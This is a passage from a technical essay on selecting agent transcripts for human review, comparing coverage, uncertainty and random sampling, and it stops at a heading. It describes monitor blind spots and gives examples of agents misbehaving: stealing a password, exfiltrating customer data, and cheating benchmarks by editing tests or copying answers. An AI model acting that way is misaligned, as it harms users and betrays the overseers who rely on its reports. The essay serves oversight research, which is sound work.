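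Part of the benefit could come from giving unusual outputs a better chance of selection. *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (2018) controlled for this by comparing DPPs with independent draws that gave each item the same chance of selection as the DPP did. The DPPs chose better small samples to stand in for a whole dataset when calculating an average or fitting a line, so the advantage came from avoiding similar items together. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), however, found only a small improvement over random choice when it used greedy k-DPP selection to choose a reference set of questions.

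A random draw from a DPP also gives each output a known inclusion probability, which reviewers need if they want to estimate how common a fault is. For a plain DPP, these probabilities are the diagonal entries of L(L + I)⁻¹, where L is the similarity table with quality included and I is a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For a k-DPP, the exact calculation is more complicated, but *Asymptotic Equivalence of Fixed-size and Varying-size Determinantal Point Processes* (2018) found that a simple approximation is very good. In the 100-output example, they can be worked out from the counts above:

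| Group | Chance for each output, no risk scores | Chance for each output, q² = true risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| B | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| C | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| D | 13.0% | 43.8% |

Greedy search provides no such probabilities. Given the same risks, it picks one output each from D, C and B every day and never picks a routine edit. It chooses at random only to break ties between equally risky outputs. Real scores would rarely tie, so almost every output's probability of being selected would be either 1 or 0. The routine edits account for 0.6 of the 2.8 expected failures, but greedy reviews would never show how often they fail, however many were done.

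## Deciding which outputs count as similar

Facility location and DPPs both start from a table of similarities. The 100-output example came with one, but for a real pool the designer has to choose a *representation* of each output, such as an embedding or a short description, and a way to compare two of them. Anything the representation leaves out has no effect on which outputs people review. If it captures only topic, for example, a selection could cover every topic in the pool and still miss most of the ways the agent behaved.

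### What each representation captures

| Representation | Outputs that count as similar | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the prompt | Responses to similar requests | Everything the AI did in response |
| Embedding of the answer | Texts with similar subjects and wording | A "not", or misconduct that takes up few words |
| Sequence of actions | Runs that use the same tools in the same order | What the agent used the tools for |
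| Description or tags written by a language model | Outputs that the model describes alike | Anything the model overlooked or had no instruction to describe |
| Internal features of a model | Texts that activate the same concepts in a model reading them | Concepts missing from the list of features |

Outputs can be compared using embeddings of their prompts, which are available before the AI answers. But this gives two answers to the same prompt a similarity of 1, even if the AI refused in one and helped with an attack in the other.

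Answer embeddings can miss reversals of meaning. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports a similarity of 0.9 between "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real", using a general-purpose embedding model. The similarity between "I deleted the backup" and "I did not delete the backup" could be just as high.

Comparing sequences of actions can reveal differences in behavior that comparing wording would miss. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) measures wording and tool use separately, because models can match on one and differ on the other. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) used patterns of actions to split 1,666 failed coding runs into two groups, one stuck in a loop of edits and one that gave up early. These patterns predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.659 for run length alone. However, if the sequence records only "open file", reading a manual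 looks the same as reading a file of passwords.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) represents a run by its actions and the responses they received. It leaves out the agent's written reasoning because including it did not improve predictions of success. Reviewers may still want the reasoning, since it can show why an agent did something.

Internal features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had Llama 3.3 70B read each text and recorded the highest level each feature reached. The method works on text from any model, and designers can keep only the features that matter for their purpose. Ordinary embeddings grouped solutions to school mathematics problems by subject, such as money or time, while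 features related to step-by-step reasoning grouped them by how the writer explained the steps. In a search for text from a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the features returned one that repeated itself.

The software limited texts to 2,048 tokens, far too few for most agent transcripts. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features also had no description, possibly because the company that supplied them had removed many harmful ones, which overseers might need.

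### Same topic, different conduct

Suppose that in the 100-output example, the agent in one of the two password transcripts uses the approved tool to replace an expired password. In the other, it finds a colleague's password in a private file and logs in with it. Both transcripts are about passwords, so a topic embedding might give them a similarity of 0.95. Suppose also that the 60 edits come in two styles, 30 of each, and that the similarity between styles is 0.99.

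With five reviews, facility location first selects an edit, a test, a configuration change and one of the two password transcripts, chosen by coin toss. Adding the other password transcript would raise the coverage score by 0.05 points, while adding an edit in the other style would raise it by 30 × 0.01 = 0.30, so the fifth review goes to another routine edit. Half the time, nobody reads the transcript with the stolen password, even though the coverage score is always 99.95 out of 100.

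A representation of what the agent did might give the two password transcripts a similarity of only 0.1. The second would then add 0.90 and get the fifth review.

### Same conduct, different wording

The opposite mistake wastes reviews on one behaviour. Suppose the 60 routine edits come from six codebases, ten from each, and differences in file names and vocabulary reduce the similarity between edits from different codebases to 0.5. Reviewing the first edit gains 10 + 50 × 0.5 = 35 points, a test gains 30 and a configuration change gains 8. After those three reviews, an edit from each of the other five codebases gains 5, while a password transcript gains 2. Six of the first eight reviews go to routine edits, and none go to group D.

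Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe this problem in coding agents, whose actions can cluster by codebase instead of by purpose. To solve it, they have a language model describe each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, without naming files or libraries. Two agents looking up a function in different codebases should then get almost the same description.

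Their tool uses these descriptions to find actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others. They tested it on three sets of runs in which agents had cheated by copying answers from a project's version history or changing the tests. The table gives the average position of the first confirmed cheating action in the review order.

| Runs | Descriptions | Raw text | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
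| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

On SWE-bench, the tool did no better than chance with raw text. The results depend on having a suitable comparison group. Zhong and colleagues note that a fault found in only one or a few runs may not form a visible cluster.

Describing an action can be easier than recognising it as cheating. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking through the version history, the model called this "a routine investigation step". But plain descriptions were enough to group such actions (79 of 4,006) into a cluster that a person could spot within minutes.

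### Comparing long transcripts

A transcript may have hundreds of steps. One common method is to embed each step and average the results, but this can hide a single bad step. Suppose two transcripts of 200 steps are identical, except that one step in the second copies customer data to an outside server. If the routine steps are all alike and the bad one has a similarity of 0 to them, the two averages still have a similarity of

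199 ÷ √(199² + 1) = 0.99999.

Averaging also ignores order, so asking permission and then deleting a file looks the same as deleting it and then asking. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds to the average the variation between steps and the embeddings of the first, middle and last steps. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026), a study of robots, keeps every step and aligns two runs in order, even if one moves faster than the other.

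Facility location can also avoid averaging by treating each step in the pool as a customer and each transcript as a warehouse. A selected transcript then covers any step that resembles one of its own. In the example, the bad step makes up 1/200 of its transcript's share of the score, which is about 400 times its effect on the average. The score is still submodular, but long transcripts tend to score higher, so gains in score should be compared per hour of review.

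Another option is to summarise outputs before comparing them. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), Claude reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred, then summarises many of these summaries together. The second stage can reveal a scheme such as a click farm, in which each click looks harmless. Anthropic staff judged that 96% of the first-stage summaries were accurate enough to assess harm and 98% were complete enough to do so. At those rates, about 4,000 of every 100,000 summaries would be too inaccurate and 2,000 would leave out too much.

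### Clio and later systems

Anthropic's Clio groups conversations by AI-written summaries. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done.
2. The system creates an embedding of each answer.
3. The k-means method groups similar answers, sometimes into thousands of clusters.
4. Claude names each cluster after reading a sample of its summaries, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy.

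The question in the first step determines which conversations are close together. A question about the topic groups them by subject, and one about the user's prompting style groups them by how people write their requests. For agents, a review team might ask what the agent did without being told to.

Clio revealed a network of accounts producing text to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

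In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The categories were topics, so the test didn't measure how well Clio separates good conduct from bad. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, and warn that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

*TraceDance* (2026) applied the same approach to 20,000 agent sessions, describing each with one short phrase for the subject area and another for the type of task. When software had shortened a session's history to save space, the descriptions covered only the part before the first cut, so anything the agent did later had no effect on how the session was grouped.

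*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) groups individual steps instead of whole runs. Embeddings take little enough compute to sort every step. A language model takes much more, but it can follow a written definition of each group. Dar warns that long blocks of code can disturb the clustering, and that groups based on old data may not suit new behaviour.

Grouping failures by cause is harder, because different tasks can expose the same error and similar failures can have different causes. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reduces the part of the embedding that all failure descriptions share, then has an AI judge check pairs of close neighbours. Vague labels such as "verification" can also merge several distinct faults, so *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tells its labelling model to name concrete behaviour.

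It may also be better to group outputs by something other than their text. *FailureScope* (2026) found that grouping failures by which models failed each task was more useful than grouping them by the task's wording. This method needs several models to attempt the same tasks, so it suits tests better than everyday use.

### Task labels or prompt embeddings?

A company often knows which task each output belongs to, so it could spread its reviews across tasks without using embeddings. Arabelly and colleagues compared the two approaches for choosing training prompts. They used two pools of prompts, FLAN V2, which had 90,000 prompts from 1,691 tasks, and Dolly, which had 13,500 prompts from eight tasks.

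The "even" method gave each task about the same number of prompts. The "weighted" method guaranteed each task a small minimum and gave more to tasks on which the model had low average confidence. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly after training on each selection.

| Selection | FLAN, 20,000 | FLAN, 30,000 | FLAN, 45,000 | Dolly, 3,000 | Dolly, 6,000 |
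|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.67 | 46.28 | 47.85 | 33.33 | 34.65 |
| Facility location, cosine similarity | 44.49 | 45.18 | 46.51 | 34.03 | 35.52 |
| DPP | 45.58 | 46.87 | 47.84 | 31.02 | 32.70 |
| Even across tasks | 45.83 | 46.25 | 48.63 | 33.62 | 32.65 |
| Weighted across tasks | 47.88 | 48.34 | 48.46 | 39.74 | 38.93 |

The improvement came from the weighting; neither an even spread across tasks nor coverage of prompt embeddings was reliably better than random selection. But choosing individual prompts with the lowest confidence did worse than random on FLAN, so task labels seem to have helped mainly by letting the method average confidence over a whole task. The weighting probably also favoured tasks with long answers, because Arabelly and colleagues calculated confidence by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer.

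The similarity formula also affected performance. With 30,000 FLAN prompts, changing one of its settings shifted facility location's score between 45.31 and 46.92, a larger difference than the one between random selection and the DPP.

This is only indirect evidence for oversight, because the study measured accuracy after training rather than the number of faults found. On a second benchmark, no method was consistently best. Task labels have the same weakness as prompt embeddings, since they contain no information about how the AI behaved.

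### Checks before trusting a representation

The team can first check whether the representation separates known failures from normal outputs. It can take faulty outputs from past reviews, or *seeded test cases* (outputs with a known fault that it plants in the pool), and mix them with normal outputs from the same tasks. If the tasks differ, the failures may stand apart only because of their topic. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs share a fault. By chance, about 2% of a faulty output's nearest neighbours would have the same fault, so if 40% did, the representation would be capturing something about that fault. The team should save one kind of fault for a final test, to avoid choosing a representation that works only for familiar faults. Outputs deliberately made to imitate harmless ones need a separate test.

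Knowing what causes the separation also helps. Ayyad and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a transcript's text whether the run had passed, and found that it relied on words including "passed" and the names of code repositories. After they removed such words, the classifier was about as accurate but relied on engineering terms instead. A review team might keep words about the outcome, but repository names could easily produce groups unrelated to conduct.

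Near-duplicate outputs should be grouped together. Zhong and colleagues adjusted their description prompt using 19 hand-picked actions, including reading lines from a file in two different codebases, until similar actions had similar embeddings. A representation that groups everything together would pass this test, so a team should also check that it separates outputs that differ. For each output, the team can write one version with the same conduct in different words and another with different conduct in nearly the same words. The representation should place the first version closer to the original.

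Reviewers' own sense of similarity is a better guide than a public ranking of embedding models. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) ranked models by how well they matched people's judgements, and this ranking correlated at only 0.62 with the models' ranking on a standard benchmark.

Finally, a selection made with one embedding should also score well on another. Scoring the first embedding's selection with the second embedding is a better test than counting the outputs that the two embeddings' selections share, because the selections may contain different examples of the same behaviour. Suppose that, on the second embedding, a random selection has an average coverage of 0.60, the second embedding's own selection has 0.80 and the first embedding's has 0.75. The first selection then achieves (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (0.80 − 0.60) = 75% of the second selection's gain over random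 selection.

When Zhong and colleagues switched to older, weaker models for both descriptions and embeddings, the first cheating action still ranked between second and fourth on average. If a team's selections change a lot when it switches embeddings, reviewers can read some of the outputs that only one embedding selects to see whether the differences matter. If both embeddings capture something useful, the designer can add their facility-location scores, and the 63% guarantee for greedy selection still holds.

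## Coverage against uncertainty and random selection in experiments

Facility location and DPPs take some effort to set up, so a review team needs to know whether they beat simpler rules, such as reviewing the most uncertain outputs or a random sample. The experiments closest to this question test ways of finding *confident mistakes*, which are errors that a model makes with high confidence. For example, a monitor might rate a faulty output as almost certainly sound. Three papers tested such methods on the same four tasks, and their results conflict on what works.

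### Clusters and a bandit

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues proposed what they believed was the first algorithm for the search. In their example, a classifier trained on photos of black dogs and of white and brown cats may learn to tell the animals apart by colour, and then confidently label a white dog as a cat. Mistakes with a cause like this tend to occur on similar inputs, so finding one mislabelled white dog should lead to others.

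The method searches only predictions of one important class, such as "cat", with a confidence above 0.65. It sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, then treats the choice of group as a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. After checking one item from each group, it always takes the next item from the group with the highest

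share of checks that found a mistake + √(2 ln t ÷ checks in the group),

where t is the number of checks so far. (The full version also subtracts the cost of each check and allows for groups running out of items.) The second term favours groups that reviewers have rarely checked. If 10 checks in one group found 3 mistakes and 2 checks in another found none, the groups score 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.00 and 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the next check goes to the second group.

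Two of the four tasks were to classify sentences about films, one by sentiment and the other by whether they were objective. The third was to judge the sentiment of Amazon book reviews after training on electronics reviews, and the fourth was to tell cats from dogs. With a budget of 20% of the pool, the bandit came closer to the best possible policy on all four tasks than choosing items at random, choosing the least confident predictions or choosing the items least like the training data.

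The method depends on the mistakes being concentrated in a few groups. If they were spread evenly, it would do no better than picking groups at random. It also needs many reviews, because it uses one on every group before it can favour any. With 50 groups, a team that could do only 50 reviews would use them all in that first round.

### Rewarding variety

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that the bandit earns as much for a near-copy of a known mistake as for a new kind. On the cat and dog photos, most of its first five finds were similar-looking tabbies near a cage. They proposed scoring the set of confirmed mistakes, M, by coverage:

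U(M) = the sum, over every item i in the pool, of c(i) × the largest s(i, j) for any j in M,

where c(i) is the classifier's confidence in its prediction for item i. This is facility location with two changes. Only confirmed mistakes count as warehouses, so a check that finds a correct prediction adds nothing, and each customer counts in proportion to the classifier's confidence.

The score is monotone and submodular, so greedy selection would reach at least 63% of the maximum if it knew where all the mistakes were. Since it doesn't, Bansal and Weld multiply each item's possible gain by an estimated chance that the item is a mistake. The estimate starts from the classifier's confidence and changes as verdicts arrive:

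estimated chance = (λ × starting chance + mistakes found in the group) ÷ (λ + checks in the group).

The number λ sets how much weight the starting chance gets. With λ = 5 and a starting chance of 0.20, finding 3 mistakes in 5 checks raises the estimate to (1 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.40.

Across the four tasks, the method scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit on this measure. Bansal and Weld also compared it with greedy selection that knew every mistake in advance. On average, the method reached 60.9% of the greedy score (they write "within 60.9%"), ranging from 48% on the photos to 74% on the Amazon reviews. The greedy score may be below the best possible one, because greedy selection isn't always optimal. Bansal and Weld also reported that the method beat searching the least confident predictions on all four tasks.

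### Why the coverage score failed

*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) reports the opposite of that last result. Maurer and Bennette drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 items from each of the four datasets and allowed 100 checks per sample. Checking the least confident predictions gave a higher coverage score than Bansal and Weld's own method on all four datasets.

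Maurer and Bennette blame the formula, which weights each mistake by the classifier's confidence in the *surrounding* items, so a low-confidence mistake can score more than a high-confidence one. The table shows an invented example with two possible mistakes. Each has ten neighbours at a similarity of 0.5, and the classifier's confidence is calibrated.

| | Confidence in the item | Confidence in its neighbours | Score if it is a mistake | Chance that it is | Expected score |
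|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.66 + 10 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 5.41 | 0.34 | 1.84 |
| Item 2 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.95 + 10 × 0.66 × 0.5 = 4.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Item 1 scores more if found, even though the classifier is less confident about it. It is also nearly seven times as likely to be a mistake, so its expected score is almost nine times as high. Maurer and Bennette found that searching uncertain items did well largely because it found more mistakes, though these were not the most informative ones about the classifier.

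This flaw explains how an uncertainty search can get the highest coverage score, but not why the two papers got opposite results with the same score. Their set-ups differed, with Bansal and Weld using test sets of up to 5,000 items and Maurer and Bennette using samples of 1,000 and a deeper network for the photos.

Maurer and Bennette also questioned the aim of the search. If a calibrated classifier gives many predictions a confidence of 0.65, about 35% of them should be wrong, and finding those errors reveals nothing new about the classifier. They wanted to find places where it is wrong more often than its confidence implies. Their score is

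W(M) is the sum of ln[1 ÷ (1 − c)] over the mistakes in M, minus the average distance from an item in the pool to the nearest mistake in M.

Here c is the classifier's confidence in the mistaken prediction, which corrects the earlier flaw. A mistake at confidence 0.66 is worth 1.08, one at 0.95 is worth 3.00 and one at 0.99 is worth 4.61. The second part is a facility-location term that rewards mistakes spread across the pool. Its influence fades during the search because the average distance has a lower limit, while every new mistake adds to the first part. The balance between the two parts also depends on the scale of the distances, so a designer has to set it deliberately.

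To estimate the chance of a mistake, the method fits a simple statistical model to the verdicts so far. Until those verdicts include both a mistake and a correct prediction, it assumes a chance of 1 − c, where c is the classifier's confidence. The expected reward is then (1 − c) × ln[1 ÷ (1 − c)], which is 0.37 at a confidence of 0.66 and 0.15 at 0.95. The method therefore favours the least confident items at first, as an uncertainty search does. It shifts to confident predictions only once the verdicts suggest that they are wrong more often than the classifier's confidence implies.

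Each method optimises a different score, so Maurer and Bennette compared the methods using the ratio of mistakes found to mistakes expected from the classifier's confidence. For example, 100 checks at a confidence of 0.9 should find 10 mistakes, so finding 18 gives a ratio of 1.8.

On the two film tasks, all four methods had similar ratios. The classifiers for those tasks were most overconfident just above the 0.65 threshold, so the uncertain items were good ones to check. On the Amazon reviews and the photos, overconfidence was greatest at higher confidence levels, and the facility-location method typically did best. On the photos, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's method and 1.6 times that of the bandit and the uncertainty search.

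So coverage helped when the model was most overconfident about the predictions it was surest of. But the new method also changed the reward and the way of estimating errors, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from coverage. Neither Bansal and Weld nor Maurer and Bennette tested random selection. The models were small classifiers, mostly based on word counts, and existing labels stood in for human reviewers. With budgets of 10% to 20% of the pool, the methods also had many more verdicts to learn from than a company gets by reading 50 of 100,000 flagged transcripts.

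### Choosing translations for people to score

*How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) examines which texts people should score when comparing translation systems. A good selection ranks the systems in the same order as scoring every text would. The researchers had human scores for the full test sets, so they could check the ranking from each selection against the ranking from the full set.

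They tested nine language pairs from a 2023 evaluation campaign and selected between 5% and 50% of the texts. Several selection rules used an automatic metric that estimates translation quality, much as a monitor estimates risk. The coverage method applied k-means to the source texts. In the table, 100% would mean that the selected texts gave the same result as the full test set for every comparison between two systems, including how statistically certain that result was.

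| Texts selected | Agreement with the full result |
|---|---|
| Those whose automatic scores rank the systems most like the overall ranking | 93.4% |
| Those that the systems translate most differently | 93.0% |
| Those whose automatic scores vary most between systems | 93.0% |
| Those with the lowest automatic scores | 92.6% |
| One from each k-means group | 92.3% |
| Random | 91.6% |
| One from each k-means group, weighted by group size | 91.5% |

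Selecting for coverage worked slightly better than selecting at random, and selecting by disagreement between systems worked better than both. These differences are small but can save a good deal of work. To match the results of random selection, people had to score only 71% as many texts when they used the rule in the first row, and 77% as many when they chose the texts that systems translated most differently.

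Many uses of coverage assume that the human score for one text applies to its whole group. The experiment in the last row tested this assumption by weighting each text by the size of its group, which made the result worse.

The advantage over random selection was also unreliable. On the previous year's data, choosing the texts that systems translated most differently did worse than random selection for 9 of 14 language pairs. The rules based on automatic scores needed a good metric, and with older metrics that only compare strings of text, they did no better than random selection and sometimes worse. Random selection was also the most accurate way to estimate the systems' average scores, with a mean error of 0.008, compared with 0.028 to 0.055 for the other main rules.

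Zouhar and colleagues warn that selecting texts by an automatic metric can hide the metric's blind spots. Their goal of ranking translation systems also differs from an overseer's. A text that every system translates equally badly doesn't help rank them, but a failure shared by every model could be the most important one for an overseer to find.

### Finding more of a known error

Reviewers who have found a few examples of a fault may want to find other errors that fit the same pattern. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested which examples to show a person for this purpose. It used online comments that people had already labelled for toxicity and sorted into "slices". Some slices contained comments about a group of people, such as women or Christians, and others contained comments that drew a particular reaction from readers, such as "disagree".

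A classifier was trained to identify comments belonging to a slice, using either the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B or features from a sparse autoencoder. For the "disagree" slice, the experiment compared three uncertainty rules, three diversity rules and random selection. The uncertainty rules reached higher accuracy with fewer labels under both representations.

The best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels, or 2% of the 12,504 available, but it needed careful tuning. A simpler classifier using the autoencoder features reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. A few hundred labels were enough for high accuracy on the slices about women and Christians, which have recognisable vocabulary, but accuracy on "disagree" and "sad" sometimes improved little even with nearly 1,000.

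Accuracy can be misleading for this kind of task. If 20% of comments belonged to a slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate without finding any of those comments. The search also starts from labelled examples of the pattern, so the results apply to finding more cases of a known fault, not to finding the first case of a new one. The comparison of selection rules covered only one slice.

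### An exploring agent against fixed samples

An AI agent can also decide what to read next. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) compared this approach with fixed samples on 26.5 million Slovak web pages collected for training language models. The agent could count and search pages, test a defect-detection rule on the whole collection, and read up to 300 pages. For comparison, the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, read 300 pages chosen by one of four fixed sampling rules.

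Each search produced candidate rules for picking out groups of defective pages, and a native speaker then judged samples of the pages they selected without knowing where the pages came from. The researchers counted a rule as confirmed if the speaker judged at least five of its pages and found at least half of those defective.

| Pages the model read | Number read | Confirmed rules | Kinds of defect | Cost |
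|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence that the page is in Slovak | 300 | 4 | 3 | $1.03 |
| Random | 300 | 2 | 2 | $1.22 |
| Language-detection programs disagree | 300 | 2 | 2 | $1.16 |
| Many near-duplicates | 300 | 2 | 2 | $1.06 |
| Chosen by the agent, three runs | 173–197 | 2–3 | 2–3 | $2.21–$2.84 |

The low-confidence sample produced more confirmed rules than any agent run, for less than half the cost. But only the agent had a confirmed rule for a family of adult spam pages. Each of its three rules for this spam matched between 0.20% and 0.39% of the collection, so a random sample of 300 would include about one page matching each rule on average, too few to reveal a pattern. However, searching by a profanity count already stored with the pages would have found these pages directly.

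The largest defect was a network of 1.4 million machine-generated pages, 5.3% of the collection. Their language-confidence scores averaged 0.98, so neither this score nor the duplicate count could separate them from ordinary pages. A random sample of 300 would include about 16 of them, and the model that read the random sample identified the network. Random selection may be enough to find a common fault that the available scores don't detect.

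The agent's main advantage was that it measured how widespread each defect was. It could check all 26.5 million pages against its seven rules in 0.7 seconds, using information already stored with each page. A review team could likewise use the first example of a fault to search the whole pool for others, instead of reading every case.

The comparison has several limits. The agent had tools and could read whole pages, while the model reading the fixed samples saw only the first 400 characters of each page. Šuppa and colleagues ran each fixed sample only once, and one person judged all 255 labelled pages. None of the rules was a coverage method, and the pages were training data rather than the outputs of an AI system under review.

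### Small and large budgets

In active learning, the best selection rule can depend on how many labels people provide. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) argued that a model learns more from typical examples when labels are few, and more from unusual or uncertain examples when labels are plentiful.

One of their mathematical examples shows why. Suppose 80% of cases belong to an easy region and 20% to a hard region where learning takes ten times as many labels. With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the model's error is

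0.8 × e^(−m₁) + 0.2 × e^(−0.1 × m₂).

The first label in the easy region reduces the error by 0.51, the fourth by 0.025 and the fifth by 0.009. The first label in the hard region reduces it by 0.019. The best plan is therefore to put the first four labels in the easy region and the fifth in the hard one.

Their method, TypiClust, divides the pool into clusters and picks an item from the densest part of each. On standard image collections, with about one to ten new labels per class in each round, it clearly beat random selection, while the uncertainty methods did no better than random. Picking a random item from each cluster instead lost much of the gain, so both spreading the labels out and choosing typical items mattered.

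A model trained on a handful of labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly. Hacohen and colleagues tested whether this explained the result by measuring uncertainty with a second network trained on every label in the collection. Selecting uncertain images still worked badly with few labels, even worse than with the unreliable scores, because hard examples were the wrong ones to start with.

Later work on images supports the finding. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) introduced MaxHerding, which is greedy facility location with a similarity that falls smoothly with distance. It beat existing methods on several image collections when few labels were available. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) compared MaxHerding with other methods across a wide range of labeling budgets. The table shows the average gain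 or loss in accuracy relative to random selection, in percentage points. "Uncertainty" means selecting the images with the smallest margin between the two most likely classes.

| Image collection | Label budget | Uncertainty | Facility location | k-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Small | −0.3 | +4.1 | −4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Medium | −0.4 | +2.8 | −11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Large | +1.1 | −2.2 | −9.6 |
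| ImageNet | Small | +1.8 | +10.6 | −6.6 |
| ImageNet | Large | +0.9 | −1.2 | −12 |

On all five image collections in the study, facility location beat uncertainty selection with small budgets and lost to it with large ones. K-centre selection, which also aims for coverage but favours outliers, did worse than random selection at every budget. So methods that choose typical items have the advantage when labels are few, but a team can't expect the same from every method that spreads out its choices.

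Which budgets count as small depends on the data and the model, and is hard to know in advance. Bae and colleagues sorted the budgets into ranges by hand. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes an automatic test for choosing between the two kinds of method, but when Bae and colleagues tried to reproduce it, small details changed the answer and the results were much worse than the published ones. They instead combine coverage and uncertainty in one score, which did better than either alone at every budget in the table.

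None of these studies confirms the budget effect for language models, and the results on text are mixed. Selecting by uncertainty worked best in the comparison on toxic comments, even with a small share of the labels. But in Arabelly and colleagues' study of training prompts, neither low confidence nor facility location reliably beat random selection.

The budget effect also concerns training, so it doesn't carry over directly to a team that wants to catch failures. In the 100-output example, facility location needs a *larger* budget to be useful, because it doesn't select a password output until the fourth review. Fifty reviews a week would be a small budget for training a new monitor, and might be best used on typical outputs, but reviewing those outputs would catch few failures.

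### Which method to use

If a monitor's scores are informative, a team looking for more cases of a known fault should start with uncertainty or disagreement. Coverage makes most sense for training a new monitor on few verdicts, or for checking outputs that the monitor passes with high confidence. When checking those outputs, the team should focus on the kinds where verdicts have already shown the monitor to be overconfident. Random selection is a reasonable first choice when a fault may be common and nobody has a score that detects it. The team should use a more complicated rule only if it beats random selection on the team's own data.

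That test is necessary because none of these experiments measured human oversight of AI agents. Most of them used existing labels or ratings instead of reviewers. In the Slovak study, a person did judge newly selected items, but only to check the findings after the searches had ended. No one gave reviewers a fixed number of hours with agent transcripts chosen by coverage, by uncertainty or at random, and then compared the faults they found with each method. The experiments also did not recreate the tiny review budgets and rare faults that a company like Anthropic faces.

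## Combining risk and coverage in one selection

In the 100-output example, the three outputs with the highest true risk contain 1.25 failures on average but come from only two groups. Facility location selects outputs from three groups, but they contain only 0.08 failures on average. Four common ways to combine risk and coverage are to filter by risk before diversifying, weight each output by its risk, add a separate risk term, or give each group a quota.

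### Filter by risk, then diversify

The simplest combination has two steps:

1. Keep the M outputs with the highest risk scores.
2. Run facility location, or another coverage method, on those M outputs alone.

With M = 40 and accurate scores, the filter keeps groups B, C and D, and facility location picks one output from each. Reviewers find 0.67 failures on average. With M = 10, only C and D remain. After one pick from each, no other output improves coverage, so the third pick is random and the average rises to 0.77. At M = 3 the method ranks by risk alone, and at M = 100 it uses facility location alone.

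Greedy selection keeps its 63% guarantee in the second step, but only for coverage of the outputs that passed the filter. If the monitor gives both password outputs a score of 0, reviewers can't see either of them unless M is at least 99.

### Weight each output by its risk

Instead of removing low-risk outputs, a designer can make them count for less:

F(S) = the sum, over every output i in the pool, of r(i) × the largest s(i, j) for any j in S.

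Bae and colleagues use this formula with uncertainty in place of risk. They also show that a filter followed by clustering is a special case, in which every weight below the cutoff is 0.

In the 100-output example, the gain from picking a group's first output is now the group's size times its risk, which is the group's expected number of failures.

| Group | Outputs | True risk, each | Gain from the first pick |
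|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| B | 30 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| C | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| D | 2 | 0.60 | 1.2 |

Greedy selection takes D first, then A and B. These three outputs contain 0.60 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.63 expected failures, half as many as the top three by risk but nearly eight times as many as the three that plain facility location selects. The 63% guarantee still holds because the weights are never negative.

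The width of the similarity measure sets the balance between risk and coverage. If each output resembled only itself, the score would be the sum of the selected risks, and the method would pick the same outputs as a ranking by risk. As labels accumulate, Bae and colleagues narrow the distance at which two images count as similar, which gradually shifts the selection from coverage towards uncertainty.

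The weights apply to the outputs that a selection represents, so the selected output may be harmless. Suppose two transcripts have a risk of 0.60 each and a similarity of 0.3 to each other, and a bland transcript with a risk of 0.01 has a similarity of 0.8 to both. Selecting the bland one scores 0.01 + 2 × 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.97, while selecting a risky one scores 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.79. The reviewer would then read the bland transcript and probably find nothing wrong. A designer can prevent this by allowing only risky outputs to be selected, though this brings back the weakness of a filter.

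### Minimum weights

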